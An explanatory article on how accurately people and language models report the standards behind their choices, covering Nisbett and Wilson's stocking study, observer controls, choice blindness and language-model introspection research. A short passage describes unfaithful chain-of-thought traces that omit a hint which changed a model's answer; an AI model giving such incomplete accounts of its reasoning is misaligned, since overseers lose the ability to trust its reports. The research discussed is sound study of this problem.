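# How reliably people and language models report the standards they decide by

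## Decision standards, stated reasons and how the two are compared

People can usually say how they made a choice, and so can language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A self-report is an agent's own account of its standard, its reasons or its likely behaviour. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have tried to find out how often self-reports are true, which first requires deciding what would make one true. Suppose a woman views two flats, rents the cheaper one and tells a friend that price mattered most. Renting the cheaper flat does not by itself make her report true, because she may have wanted that flat for some other reason and mentioned price because people usually do.

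A person's decision standard is whatever her choices depend on. It can be a set of weights, a threshold or a rule, and she has to get different things right to describe each one accurately.

### Weights, thresholds and rules

A weight is how much one attribute of an option counts in a choice. The simplest way to get from weights to a choice is the linear choice rule: multiply the value of each attribute by its weight, add up the products, and take the option with the higher total. Rent comes in euros and commuting time in minutes, so the attributes need a common scale first. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, a study of language models that choose between products, scale each attribute by its range. With w for the weight, the score of an option x is

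score(x) = Σ wᵢ · (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the attributes. The fraction is 0 when an attribute sits at the bottom of its range and 1 when it sits at the top. A negative weight means that less is better. For the two flats, some invented numbers:

| Attribute | Range | Flat A | Flat B | A, scaled | B, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent (euros) | 800–1,600 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
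| Commute (minutes) | 10–60 | 45 | 15 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Size (square metres) | 30–80 | 50 | 55 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

If the woman's weights are −0.5 for rent, −0.3 for commute and +0.2 for size, flat A scores −0.255 and flat B −0.305, so she takes A, and price did matter most. If her weights are instead −0.3 for rent, −0.1 for commute and +0.6 for size, flat A scores 0.095 and flat B 0.065. She still takes A, although size now counts for twice as much as rent. A single choice therefore can't show which set of weights she used, but a regression on a long run of her choices can estimate them. These estimates are called fitted weights.

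Which standard "mattered most" depends on the range of flats, because the weight on rent measures how much the whole difference in rent between the cheapest and the most expensive flat matters to the person choosing. If the woman who cares about size had looked at flats from 800 to 2,400 euros, with the same tastes, her rent weight would have doubled to −0.6 and matched her size weight in magnitude. So her claim about price is not definitely true or false until someone specifies which flats she was choosing among.

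A threshold is how strong the evidence must be before an agent says yes, convicts or acts. A landlord might use an applicant's income and references to estimate how likely she is to pay, and accept her if the estimate reaches 90%. A second landlord might weigh income and references in the same way but accept at 70%. The two would rank all applicants identically but disagree about those with estimates between 70% and 90%. A person can therefore describe his weights correctly and still be wrong about his threshold.

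Some standards are rules that allow no trade-offs, such as "never a ground-floor flat" or "take the cheapest, and if two cost the same, the nearer one". A low enough rent can make up for a bad floor in the linear formula, but not under the ground-floor rule. If a statistician fits weights to the choices of someone who follows that rule, ground floors will get a large negative weight. That weight may predict the person's choices very well, but it wrongly implies that a large enough discount would change their mind.

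### What she says, what she chooses and what happened in between

The woman's statement that price mattered most, the pattern in her choices, and the process that produced those choices can all differ. She might have weighed the attributes against each other, or she might have ruled out everything more than fifty minutes from work and taken the cheapest of what remained. Fitted weights summarise how her choices vary with the recorded attributes, but many different processes could yield the same weights.

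When stated standards conflict with behaviour, researchers mostly trust the behaviour. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the consensus in the field would always favour the best outside model of a mind, built from neural and behavioural evidence, over the person's own account of her mental processes. But the model fitted in a given study may not be the best one. If the woman cared about daylight and nobody recorded it, the fitted model will give weight to another attribute that tends to go with daylight, and her correct report will look like a mistake.

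Decision standards are a comparatively good place to test self-knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) describes what the philosopher Alvin Goldman calls the problem of calibration: a scientist can identify pain from a brain scan only after matching earlier scans with what people said they felt, so the check on introspection already relies on introspection. By contrast, an observer can study how much weight a person or model gives a factor by looking at their choices, without asking them.

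### Accurate, grounded and privileged

A self-report is accurate if it matches the standard that the agent's behaviour shows, however the agent arrived at the report. It is grounded if the internal state or process it describes caused the report. Atkinson and colleagues make the same distinction, call the two properties "faithfulness" and "grounding", and keep the word "introspection" for reports that have both.

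A report can be accurate without being grounded. Suppose a man has no idea why he chose the flat he rents, but answers "the rent, I suppose" because he knows that most people care about rent. His choices over the years show that rent does carry the most weight with him, so his answer is correct, but it is a guess from common sense. This becomes clear when we consider what he would have said if his standard had been different. If he had chosen flats by the colour of the front door, he would still have said rent. His answer is also a confabulation, which is a sincere explanation, correct or not, that does not come from knowledge of the real cause.

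Common sense can also cause a less obvious problem by shaping the choice as well as the report. Atkinson and colleagues suspect this happens in language models that haven't been trained on particular preferences. These models' reports match their choices better than chance, and the reason may be that both draw on ordinary assumptions about what people want. Whether such reports count as grounded is debatable, because the choice and the report share a cause only if they draw on the same stored assumption, rather than on separate copies of it. Comparing reports with choices can't distinguish these two cases.

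Privileged access is information about oneself that an outsider with the same public information does not have. Philosophers use the phrase more broadly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides it into two claims: that knowledge of one's own mind is especially secure, and that people sometimes get it by a method nobody else can use on them. Experimenters test a consequence of the second claim. If the woman has such a method and it reveals her standard, her reports should be more accurate than the estimates of an outsider with the same public information. A test in which an outsider tries to match the accuracy of her reports is called an observer control.

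The woman was present at every choice she ever made. Gilbert Ryle suggested in 1949 that the gap between knowing oneself and knowing others comes from this ordinary fact and is at most one of degree. If an outsider sees a single choice and does worse than she does, the reason may be that she remembers more of her choices. To make him equally informed, a strict control shows him her earlier choices too. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) applies a similar requirement to language models. If a predictor that sees only the model's input can produce the right answers as well as the model does, the model's success is not evidence that it has access to its own internal states.

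However, a tie with the observer doesn't show that a person is confabulating. Suppose rent did drive the woman's choice, she knows that it did, and her friend guesses rent too. Her report is accurate and grounded, but her friend's guess is just as accurate because her standard is so common. Unusual standards therefore make better tests. Atkinson and colleagues draw the weights in their experiments at random, so common sense doesn't help in reporting them.

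### How anyone might know their own standard

Philosophers disagree about how people know their own minds, and their accounts lead to different expectations about how well people can report their weights. On the inner-monitoring account, one part of the mind scans the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes a version by Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, in which a simple mechanism copies a desire, adds "I desire that" to the front and stores the result as a belief. If a similar mechanism covered weights, the woman could report hers more or less directly. Goldman objected that the proposal leaves unclear how anyone could tell how strong a desire is. The objection is serious for weights, because a weight is just a strength.

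A rival family of accounts holds that people work out their own attitudes much as they work out other people's. The psychologist Daryl Bem came closest to the pure form of this view, on which a man might learn that he likes Thai food by noticing that he drives across town to get it. Greenwald (1975) quotes Bem and a co-author as limiting this kind of inference to cases where internal cues are weak, ambiguous or impossible to interpret. Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, goes further. He argues that people always learn their own attitudes by interpreting themselves, quickly and unconsciously, with the same capacity they use to read others, though he accepts that they can introspect perceptions and mental images directly. On this view, people should confabulate whenever the evidence misleads them, and a well-placed observer should know a person's attitudes nearly as well as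 she does. Critics such as Sydney Shoemaker and Richard Moran reply that the view makes people strangers to their own attitudes, to which a rational person has a more direct relation.

On Alex Byrne's account, people instead learn about their own minds by looking outward. His rule for belief is "If P, believe that you believe that P", so the woman finds out whether she thinks it will rain by considering the sky. Byrne offers similar accounts of desire and intention, and a similar account of weights might have her think about rents when asked how much rent matters to her. But thinking about a question can create an opinion where there was none, or replace the old one, as Nishi Shah and David Velleman pointed out for belief. If she is asked about a flat she took last week, the method may give her present view of how much rent matters, which may not be what moved her then.

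Each of these accounts may be right about some mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on introspection, many writers think people learn some things about themselves, including the bases of their decisions, only in the way they learn about others. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued for this view in 1977. So one can consistently hold that nobody knows a headache as its owner does and still expect the woman's explanation of her choice to be no better than her friend's.

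### Language models

A language model takes in a text and computes the probability that each possible word, or piece of a word, comes next. To write, it picks one of the probable pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The probabilities depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. (Engineers also call these "weights", but they are unrelated to the weight that an agent gives to rent.) During training, a developer runs the model on an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the word that actually came next becomes more probable. Later rounds of training turn the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions.

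Fine-tuning is additional training of an already trained model on a narrower set of examples. It often leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Fine-tuning is useful for studying self-reports because experimenters can train a model only on choices made according to decision weights that never appear in the examples, then ask it for the weights. Experimenters choose these weights themselves, so they don't have to estimate the true standard as they would for a person, though they still have to check from the model's choices that it learned the standard.

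The context window is the text available to a model while it computes the next word, including the instructions, the question and whatever it has written so far. If a model's choices and its report share a window, the model may infer its standard from the choices, as any reader could. Atkinson and colleagues therefore put each choice and each report in a separate window, so only the model's parameters can carry the standard from one to the other.

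The model computes lists of intermediate numbers, called activations or hidden states, in successive layers as it turns input text into output probabilities. Activations change with every text, unlike the model's parameters, which stay fixed while it runs. Researchers can record activations and also overwrite them mid-computation, which lets them test directly whether a model's report and its choice have a common cause. Psychologists have no comparable way to test this in the flat-hunter.

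Researchers disagree about whether a common cause is enough. Singh and colleagues require more than grounding for introspection in the strong sense. They say the model must also represent its own states, beyond having those states affect what it writes. They describe a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some measured quantity passes a limit. The message could be reliably correct, and it counts as grounded on the definitions above because the alteration causes it, but nothing in the program monitors the state as such. Singh and colleagues note that an account requiring only inference from evidence, like Carruthers's, is easier for language models to satisfy than one requiring inner monitoring.

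Many recent models also write out a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. The trace is output like any other, and it may omit the grounds on which the model's activations settled the answer. A faithful trace includes the influences that changed the answer. A trace whose steps are all valid is still unfaithful if it leaves out a hint in the question that changed the answer.

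## Why shoppers preferred one of four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a small study that researchers still cite as evidence that people don't know why they choose as they do. Interviewers in a shop, pretending to run a consumer survey, showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which pair was the best quality. After each person picked a pair, the interviewer asked why.

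People favoured the pairs on the right. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, give the percentages from a 1978 report by Wilson and Nisbett. With 52 people, they correspond to these head counts:

| Position | Share choosing it | People |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | 12% | 6 |
| Centre left | 17% | 9 |
| Centre right | 31% | 16 |
| Far right | 40% | 21 |

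If position had no effect, chance would produce a split this uneven less than 2% of the time.

Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When interviewers asked whether it might have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried look that suggested they thought they had misheard the question or the interviewer was mad. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident while trying, without success, to influence people through the smell of the garments. They found a preference for the right again when 378 people judged four different nightgowns. They were unsure of the cause, but suggested that shoppers look from left to right and hold off choosing the things they see early.

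Some of the people who denied that position influenced them may have been right. If the choices had been split evenly, 26 people would have chosen one of the two right-hand pairs, but 37 did. So position changed the choices of at least about 11 people, about a fifth of the sample, and possibly many more. None of the people whose choices it changed mentioned it.

### Missed influences and imagined ones

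Nisbett and Wilson ran several other small studies with the same design. They changed one part of a situation, measured whether the change affected people's responses, and asked the people whether it had.

In one experiment, 81 male psychology students memorised a list of word pairs, some of which the experimenters had chosen to steer later answers. A student who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, might be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight cues worked, and on average they raised the frequency of the target answer from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never gave one as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

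When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that they had probably had an effect. To find out whether these were the students whom the cues had really influenced, Nisbett and Wilson calculated an "awareness ratio" for each target word:

awareness ratio = (people who reported an influence) / (cued people who gave the target − uncued people who gave it)

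The ratio ranged from 0 to 244%. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others more than twice as many people reported one as the cue had probably affected. But each ratio must have been based on few people. If half the students saw a given cue, about eight of them gave the target answer, compared with four of the others, so the cue influenced an estimated four people. One or two chance answers would change the ratio a lot. The students' failure to mention the cues when first asked is better evidence, although their own reasons may have been partly true. "Ocean–moon" could hardly have made someone think of Tide if they had never heard of the brand, and Nisbett and Wilson accept that their cues may often have been necessary but not sufficient for a response.

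People also reported influences that the experimenters couldn't detect. In another study, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read the whole scene. Others read a version that left out a description of the baby's messy crib, a physical description of the baby, or both. The students' average ratings of the scene's emotional impact differed by less than 0.10 on a seven-point scale, whichever passage was missing. But 86% of those who had read about the crib said it had increased the impact.

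A study with a film gave a more mixed result. Ninety students watched a short documentary, some with a power saw running in the hall and some with the projector out of focus. Neither distraction detectably affected their ratings of the film. In the noise group, 55% wrongly said that the saw had lowered at least one of their ratings, but only 27% of the out-of-focus group said the same about the focus. Nisbett and Wilson call this their only demonstration of reasonably good accuracy. The experimenter had apologised for the poor conditions before asking about them, which may have encouraged people to say that the conditions mattered.

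Nisbett and Wilson picked these situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, so the studies can't show how often people misreport their reasons in ordinary life. They add that their own predictions were mostly wrong too. Most of the influences they expected had no effect, and many things they thought would make no difference did affect people.

### From wrong answers to shared theories

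Nisbett and Wilson think that people make these mistakes because they answer by some means other than introspection, rather than because they introspect badly. Their evidence is that outsiders who only hear about a situation make the same mistakes. The students who read the Updike scene without the two passages predicted that both would have increased its impact, and their predictions almost exactly matched the pattern of the other students' reports. When the experimenters described the word-pair study to a separate group, its guesses about which cues would work correlated with the original students' reports. Both the guesses and the reports were slightly negatively correlated with the cues' real effects.

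The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had found something similar in emergencies. People are less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses are present, but Latané and Darley's subjects insisted that the other witnesses had made no difference. People who only read about the experiments also said that other witnesses would make no difference.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their own responses with theories about what usually causes what, and that they mostly share these theories with the people around them. A man who is asked why he enjoyed a party might say he liked the people there. According to Nisbett and Wilson, he may have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that people he strongly disliked weren't there. His only advantage over an outsider is that he can make that check.

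This account also predicts when people will be right about their reasons. Someone who has just been hit by a stranger will correctly explain why he dislikes the stranger, because the blow is memorable and an obvious cause of dislike. A pair's position on the table is easy to notice but seems an absurd reason to prefer those stockings, so people should fail to recognize its influence even when someone suggests it.

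### Subjects and observers in the job-application study

The observer control began when Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested the theory by comparing people's reports with outsiders' guesses. They gave women the file of an applicant for a job as a crisis-centre counsellor and varied five factors independently: whether the file described her as attractive, whether she had superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, then said how each factor had influenced each judgement.

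Observers answered general questions without seeing a file, such as how knowing that someone was physically attractive would influence their liking for her. Nisbett and Bellows calculated the real effect of a factor as the difference between the average judgement made by women whose file contained it and the average made by women whose file did not. They then correlated the average reports with these effects and with the observers' average guesses. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

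| Judgement | Subjects' reports and observers' guesses | Subjects' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Nisbett and Bellows had expected the readers to do well on intelligence, since everyone knows that good credentials are a sign of it. The observers did just as well, with a correlation of 0.98 between their guesses and the real effects. On the other three judgements, the observers were about as inaccurate as the readers.

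Nisbett and Wilson conclude from this that a correct report is evidence that someone is aware of an influence only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer given a general description of the situation. They want to apply the same rule to earlier studies in which clinical psychologists and stockbrokers reported, with some accuracy, how much weight they gave each factor in their judgements. A stockbroker may only be repeating what he learned in training. So they propose asking him for his weights before he sees any cases, or asking what weights another stockbroker uses, and checking whether his report about his own judgements predicts his choices better than those answers do.

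The rule is sound, but Nisbett and Wilson also claim that the readers and the observers agreed so closely that they can hardly have reached their answers by different means. That doesn't follow for intelligence, because the readers could have noticed that the credentials were swaying them while the observers relied on common sense. Similarly, a friend's correct guess about rent doesn't show that the flat-hunter is confabulating.

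The results for liking are better evidence of a shared theory because both groups were wrong. People can discover the same truth separately, but it is harder to explain why they would make the same mistake unless they had reasoned in the same way. The readers' errors about liking also count against their having access to their own reasoning, whether or not the observers made the same errors.

Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argue that comparing subjects with observers is a confounded test, and that Nisbett and Wilson's data don't hold up under an analysis of "demand characteristics", the hints in an experiment about what the experimenter expects. The apology for the noisy film may have been one such hint. Nisbett and Wilson concede that these hints could have affected the studies in which people reported false influences, and that shoppers might have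 denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Embarrassment is less likely to explain why some students failed to mention a word pair.

### What counts as a process, and which statistics test it

In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), Smith and Miller reply that Nisbett and Wilson never define the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and state their claim in a way that nothing could refute. For example, Nisbett and Wilson asked an acquaintance how he had remembered his mother's maiden name, and he said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. Nisbett and Wilson respond that he had reported an intermediate result, and that the process that produced it remained hidden. But they could say the same about any step that anyone reported.

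The observer control partly answers this objection, since people could refute the claim by describing their influences better than observers do. But Nisbett and Wilson's view also allows for that result. They accept that a person sometimes describes her influences better than an observer because she knows what she was attending to, what she intended, or how she has reacted to similar things before, which they call access to content. Whether the woman's advantage comes from content or process matters little to anyone who wants to know if her account of her flat-hunting is true.

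Smith and Miller also say that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests, and that their own reanalysis of Nisbett and Bellows shows clear evidence of access. The original correlations are weak evidence because each rests on only five pairs of numbers, one for each factor. The correlation for sympathy was 0.14, which by the usual approximation is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91, so it doesn't show that there was no relation.

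Averaging is a deeper problem. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less by the same amount, and each reader knew exactly how it had affected her. The average effect and the average report would both be zero, so an observer who guessed that coffee doesn't matter would seem just as accurate as the readers. Averages show how well people know the typical reaction, but privileged access would be most useful to someone whose reaction was unusual. Each woman read only one version of the file, so Nisbett and Bellows couldn't check her report against how she would have judged another version. Later studies of choices between homes and between films use a stricter form of the control, with paid observers.

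Smith and Miller suspect that the 1977 article also served to protect a theory. Nisbett and Michael Storms had given insomniacs a dummy pill and told them it would make them alert. The insomniacs reported falling asleep 28% faster than before. Nisbett and Storms's explanation was that they blamed their restlessness on the pill instead of on their worries. But in interviews the insomniacs said they had forgotten about the pills after taking them, and they didn't recognise this reasoning when someone described it. Either they had reasoned that way unconsciously or the theory was wrong. If people can't report their reasoning, the interviews no longer count against the theory.

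### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

Nisbett and Wilson almost always asked people to explain a response after they had given it. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that the accuracy of an answer depends on the timing and wording of the question. On their model, a person can reliably report the information she is attending to, which she holds in short-term memory. If she thinks aloud, she puts that information into words while she is still attending to it. If someone later asks for her motives, she may have to infer an answer because she never attended to the relevant facts. They would expect such answers to be inaccurate, and they cite Nisbett and Wilson's results as an example.

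Ericsson and Simon also say that a report is more believable when it is immediate, specific and consistent with other evidence. A student who says he solved a puzzle by breaking it into subgoals could be repeating a common idea about puzzles. If he immediately names the particular subgoals, and they fit the other evidence about how he solved it, he probably remembers them.

This objection doesn't undermine the stocking result, but it limits what follows from it. Nisbett and Wilson had already conceded that their studies didn't rule out accurate reports, for example from people who were interrupted mid-process and told to watch their own thinking. Even thinking aloud might not have revealed the effect of position, because a shopper who never attended to where the stockings lay wouldn't have mentioned it.

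Thinking aloud can also change the choice. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, gave 24 students four kinds of problem and compared their accuracy when they worked silently and when they thought aloud. Thinking aloud lowered accuracy at mental addition by 14 percentage points, which is compatible with Ericsson and Simon's theory because holding partial sums in mind already strains short-term memory. But it raised accuracy by 20 points when students chose the better of two gambles, a task that met the theory's conditions for thinking aloud not to affect accuracy. A shopper who talks through her options may therefore accurately describe a choice that she would have made differently in silence. The students' retrospective reports showed substantial forgetting or invention on all four tasks, compared with what they had said while thinking aloud.

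### Whether the shoppers were asked about the right thing

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, argue that psychologists often declare people unaware of an influence after testing their awareness badly. They say a good test is reliable and sensitive, comes soon after the decision, and asks about information relevant to it. The interviewers asked the shoppers promptly, but Newell and Shanks doubt that position was the relevant thing to ask about. A shopper might have looked from left to right and switched to each new pair unless it seemed worse than the last. She would then tend to end up on the right without caring about position, and she could honestly deny that it had influenced her.

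This is a good reason to doubt that the denials show ignorance, but it doesn't make the shoppers' explanations accurate. If a shopper's choice depended on a rule for breaking ties, that rule was part of her standard, and Nisbett and Wilson record no shopper mentioning one. Because the stockings were identical, a difference in quality couldn't explain the pattern. Later experiments on choice blindness avoid the dispute over what caused the choice, because the experimenters ask people to explain a choice they never made.

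*Telling Just What We Know* (*Philosophy*, 2025) rejects the usual reading of the stocking case on different grounds. It argues that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with its psychological causes, though only the process is a proper target of introspection. It also argues that they confuse introspection with reasoning and looking back. On this view, the shopper could have known what it was like to compare the stockings and settle on one, and gone wrong only when she had to work out what had caused her choice. If so, the study is no evidence against introspection. But most people who ask someone why she chose something want to know what caused the choice, and the shopper's answer would be unreliable on that point whether it came from introspection, reasoning or memory.

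### Unpublished data and later attempts

Much of the evidence in the 1977 article was unpublished when it appeared. Nisbett and Wilson relied on interviews with subjects from two of Nisbett's earlier experiments, including the insomniacs, and on letters from two other psychologists about what their subjects had told them. They also asked other researchers for the correlations between what people said and what they did. Only three still had the data and could provide them, and all three correlations were close to zero. The study with Bellows, which the article cites as an unpublished manuscript, came out in a journal later that year. Wilson and Nisbett's 1978 report presents four experiments with the same general design, in which people's reports were again highly inaccurate. The stocking percentages come from that report, so it documents the original study and is not an independent replication.

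Other researchers have only sometimes replicated the position effect. Nakajima and colleagues cite a 2006 replication with mixed results and another, with athletic socks, that found a preference for the right only when people were short of time. A 1995 study in Californian supermarkets found that shoppers preferred the middle. When a product filled four rows, 71% of the items came from the middle two. Nakajima and colleagues repeated that study in Japan and found a modest preference for the right, with 29% of items coming from the far right row of four and 21% from the far left. They also found that diners in a campus cafeteria took about twice as many chopsticks from the right-hand bin as from the left. They recorded what people took but didn't ask why, so these field studies don't show whether people would deny that position influenced them.

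Nakajima and colleagues think the preference for the right comes from right-handedness. In an earlier experiment, Nakajima and others put a blood-pressure cuff on one of each participant's arms, supposedly for monitoring, so that people would pick items from a shelf with the other hand. Those who used their right hands took 62% of their items from the far right, and those who used their left hands took 63% from the far left. If the stockings worked the same way, Nisbett and Wilson's suggestion about shopping around was itself a plausible but mistaken theory.

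## Explaining a choice one did not make: the swapped photographs

Psychologists still disagree about why the shoppers preferred the stockings on the right, so it is hard to prove any shopper's explanation false. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem by using a card trick to have people explain choices they hadn't made.

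The experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one she found more attractive. He then laid both face down and slid one across the table for her to pick up. Each participant judged 15 pairs and explained her choice for six of them. For three of those six, each photograph had a second card hidden behind it that showed the other face. The experimenter slid across the card hidden behind the chosen photograph and covered the original with his sleeve. About two seconds after losing sight of the faces, the participant was holding a photograph of the woman she had rejected, and he asked her why she had chosen it.

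Johansson and colleagues tested 120 people but excluded two who saw through a clumsy performance of the trick. The other 118 went through 354 swaps and noticed only 46 (13%) at the time, even though any sign that something had gone wrong counted as noticing. Afterwards the experimenters asked increasingly pointed questions, described the trick, and let anyone who now claimed to have noticed it pick out the swapped photographs. Even counting all these later claims, people detected no more than 26% of the swaps. The researchers call this effect choice blindness.

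Some participants had two seconds to choose, some had five, and some had as long as they liked. Those with unlimited time caught more swaps, but two and five seconds gave similar results. It made no difference whether the two faces were fairly alike or clearly different. Even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, people noticed no more than 27% of the swaps at the time.

In an earlier version of the experiment on a computer, 18 people detected only 37% of the swaps, even though an eye-tracker confirmed that they looked at the faces both before and after choosing. People also misjudge whether they would notice a swap. Of the participants in the card experiment who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted such a swap.

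### Reasons for the wrong face

Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap scored them as just as emotional, detailed and confident as the others. Johansson and colleagues had expected people to struggle to explain a choice they hadn't made. People were no more likely to laugh or to have nothing to say after a swap. They questioned their own motives more often after one, but in only 5% of those explanations.

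These explanations averaged under 40 characters, too short to show many differences. Johansson, Hall and colleagues therefore collected longer ones in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (2006). They showed faces to 80 people and encouraged some of them to talk for up to a minute. After removing the swaps that people had detected and some unusable recordings, they compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations of swapped ones.

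The analysis used more than 30 measures, including pauses, hedges such as "perhaps", and several signs of lying. In the long explanations, people used slightly more nouns and positive adjectives about faces they had chosen than about swapped ones. But a few differences will turn up by chance in so many comparisons, and neither of these appeared in the 2005 data. The analysis was sensitive enough to detect some differences, since it found more than twenty between men's and women's explanations.

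Some of the explanations could not have been true. Johansson and colleagues give the example of a participant who had chosen a dark-haired woman over a blonde but, when shown the blonde's photograph, said "I chose her because I love blondes". Other people gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as praising a woman's smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman.

### Jam, tea and pensions

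Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, used the trick in a Swedish supermarket. Shoppers tasted two jams, chose one, tasted it again and explained why they preferred it. They did the same with two teas, smelling them instead of tasting them. Each container was two small jars glued together at the bottom, with a different product in each, so the experimenter could swap the products by turning it over. Each of the 177 shoppers in the analysis experienced one swap, of either jam or tea.

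| Response to the swap | Jam | Tea |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed it at once | 14.4% | 13.8% |
| Claimed afterwards to have noticed | 6.2% | 6.9% |
| Said only that the taste or smell had changed | 12.4% | 11.5% |

Hall and colleagues count all three responses as detection, which gives a rate of about a third. But the people in the last row thought they were trying the same product again and only found it stronger or sweeter, for example. Unlike the participants who chose between faces, shoppers detected more swaps when the products were very different, but they still detected fewer than half of the swaps between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

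McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, used a task that takes more thought. They asked 98 people in Ireland to divide an imaginary pension among three to six funds, which took nearly five minutes on average. An experimenter then showed them the portfolio with one fund replaced and asked why they had made each choice. When the new fund was similar to the old one, 24.5% of people noticed. Those who missed that swap later faced another, in which the new fund was much more or less risky, and 33.8% of them noticed. Across both swaps, people noticed 28.5% of the replacements, or 37.2% if one assumes that those who caught the first would also have caught the second.

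People caught more swaps when they took longer over their portfolios or knew more about finance, and fewer when they had chosen more funds. Missing one changed line in a list is less surprising than mistaking one face for another, so the pension result doesn't show that people are equally bad at noticing both kinds of change.

The explanations in the pension study also differed from what the "blondes" example might suggest. McLaughlin and Somerville classified 115 explanations of swaps that nobody had detected:

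- 62% described the fund that the person had really chosen.
- 20% contradicted the original choice, for example by praising Asian growth when the person had picked American and European bonds.
- 18% were vague, irrelevant or missing.

One person said they had picked a biotechnology fund because it was based on European government bonds, which was true only of the bond fund they had originally selected. The raters did not count ambiguous cases as confabulation, so 20% is probably an underestimate. Still, most of these people seem to have remembered their reasons and overlooked the change on the screen.

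Explanations of real and swapped faces might be similar because people gave their original reasons in both cases. Johansson and colleagues call this interpretation strained, because so many explanations suited the face in the person's hand. That is a good answer for faces, but for pensions, most explanations did give the person's original reasons.

### What the record of a choice can prove

The design is strong because the experimenter has a record of each person's real choice. Nisbett and Wilson could show that position influenced the shoppers as a group, but not which individuals it influenced. With the photographs, the experimenter knows which face each participant pointed to. And since there were only two, Johansson (2006), in *Choice Blindness*, his doctoral thesis, notes that she must have wanted the opposite of what she received. If she then gives a reason that fits only the rejected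 face, it is false as an explanation of her choice, and nobody has to discover her true reason to know that. (Experimenters who plant a hint in a language model's question similarly know something about the answer that they can check the model's explanation against.)

However, the record shows what she chose but not why. If she says she chose the woman for her nice eyes, and both women have nice eyes, we can't tell from the record whether that was her reason. Johansson and colleagues go too far when they call it unquestionably truthful to praise the smile of the woman originally chosen. The participant clearly remembers something about that woman, but the smile may have played no part in her choice.

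Johansson and colleagues also raise the more radical possibility that, if people talk about real and swapped choices in the same way, they usually confabulate, and truthful explanations are the exception that needs to be argued for. But two explanations can sound alike and have different sources. A witness who sincerely misremembers the colour of a car may sound just like one who remembers it correctly, but this doesn't show that witnesses never remember correctly.

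The comparison also leaves out the people most likely to know their reasons. Someone who clearly remembers her choice is more likely to catch the swap, and the researchers remove detected swaps before comparing explanations in detail. They cannot remove the equivalent cases from the real choices. So the swapped explanations come disproportionately from people who remember their choices poorly, and they may be weak evidence about everyone else.

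A method that fails when the photographs are swapped may work well the rest of the time. Suppose a participant answers by looking at the photograph in her hand and saying what she likes about it, much as Byrne's account of self-knowledge would suggest. She will often be right if it shows the face she chose, because what she likes now is probably what she liked a few seconds ago, but the same method gives her a false answer after a swap. She might instead rely on the shared theories that Nisbett and Wilson describe, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. It does show that people can sincerely give convincing reasons without access to the real ones. We don't yet know how often they do so when nobody has tampered with their choice.

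### Moore and Haggard's objection

James Moore and Patrick Haggard, neuroscientists at University College London, responded to the 2006 analysis with a commentary. They argue that the trick creates an unusual situation in which confabulating is the easiest way to make sense of what happened. A participant who is handed the wrong face can either accept that her action has failed or come up with a new reason for it. Since she probably doesn't care much which face she picked, she comes up with a reason. Moore and Haggard propose repeating the experiment with moral decisions. They also suspect that some participants notice a mismatch but don't want to tell the experimenter.

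Moore and Haggard defend people's awareness of their actions more than their knowledge of their reasons. They cite an experiment in which surgeons electrically stimulated a region of patients' brains involved in movement. Weak currents gave patients an urge to move, and stronger ones produced the movement, so the feeling of intending doesn't seem to be a story people invent after acting. But Moore and Haggard accept that people confabulate more often about why they acted.

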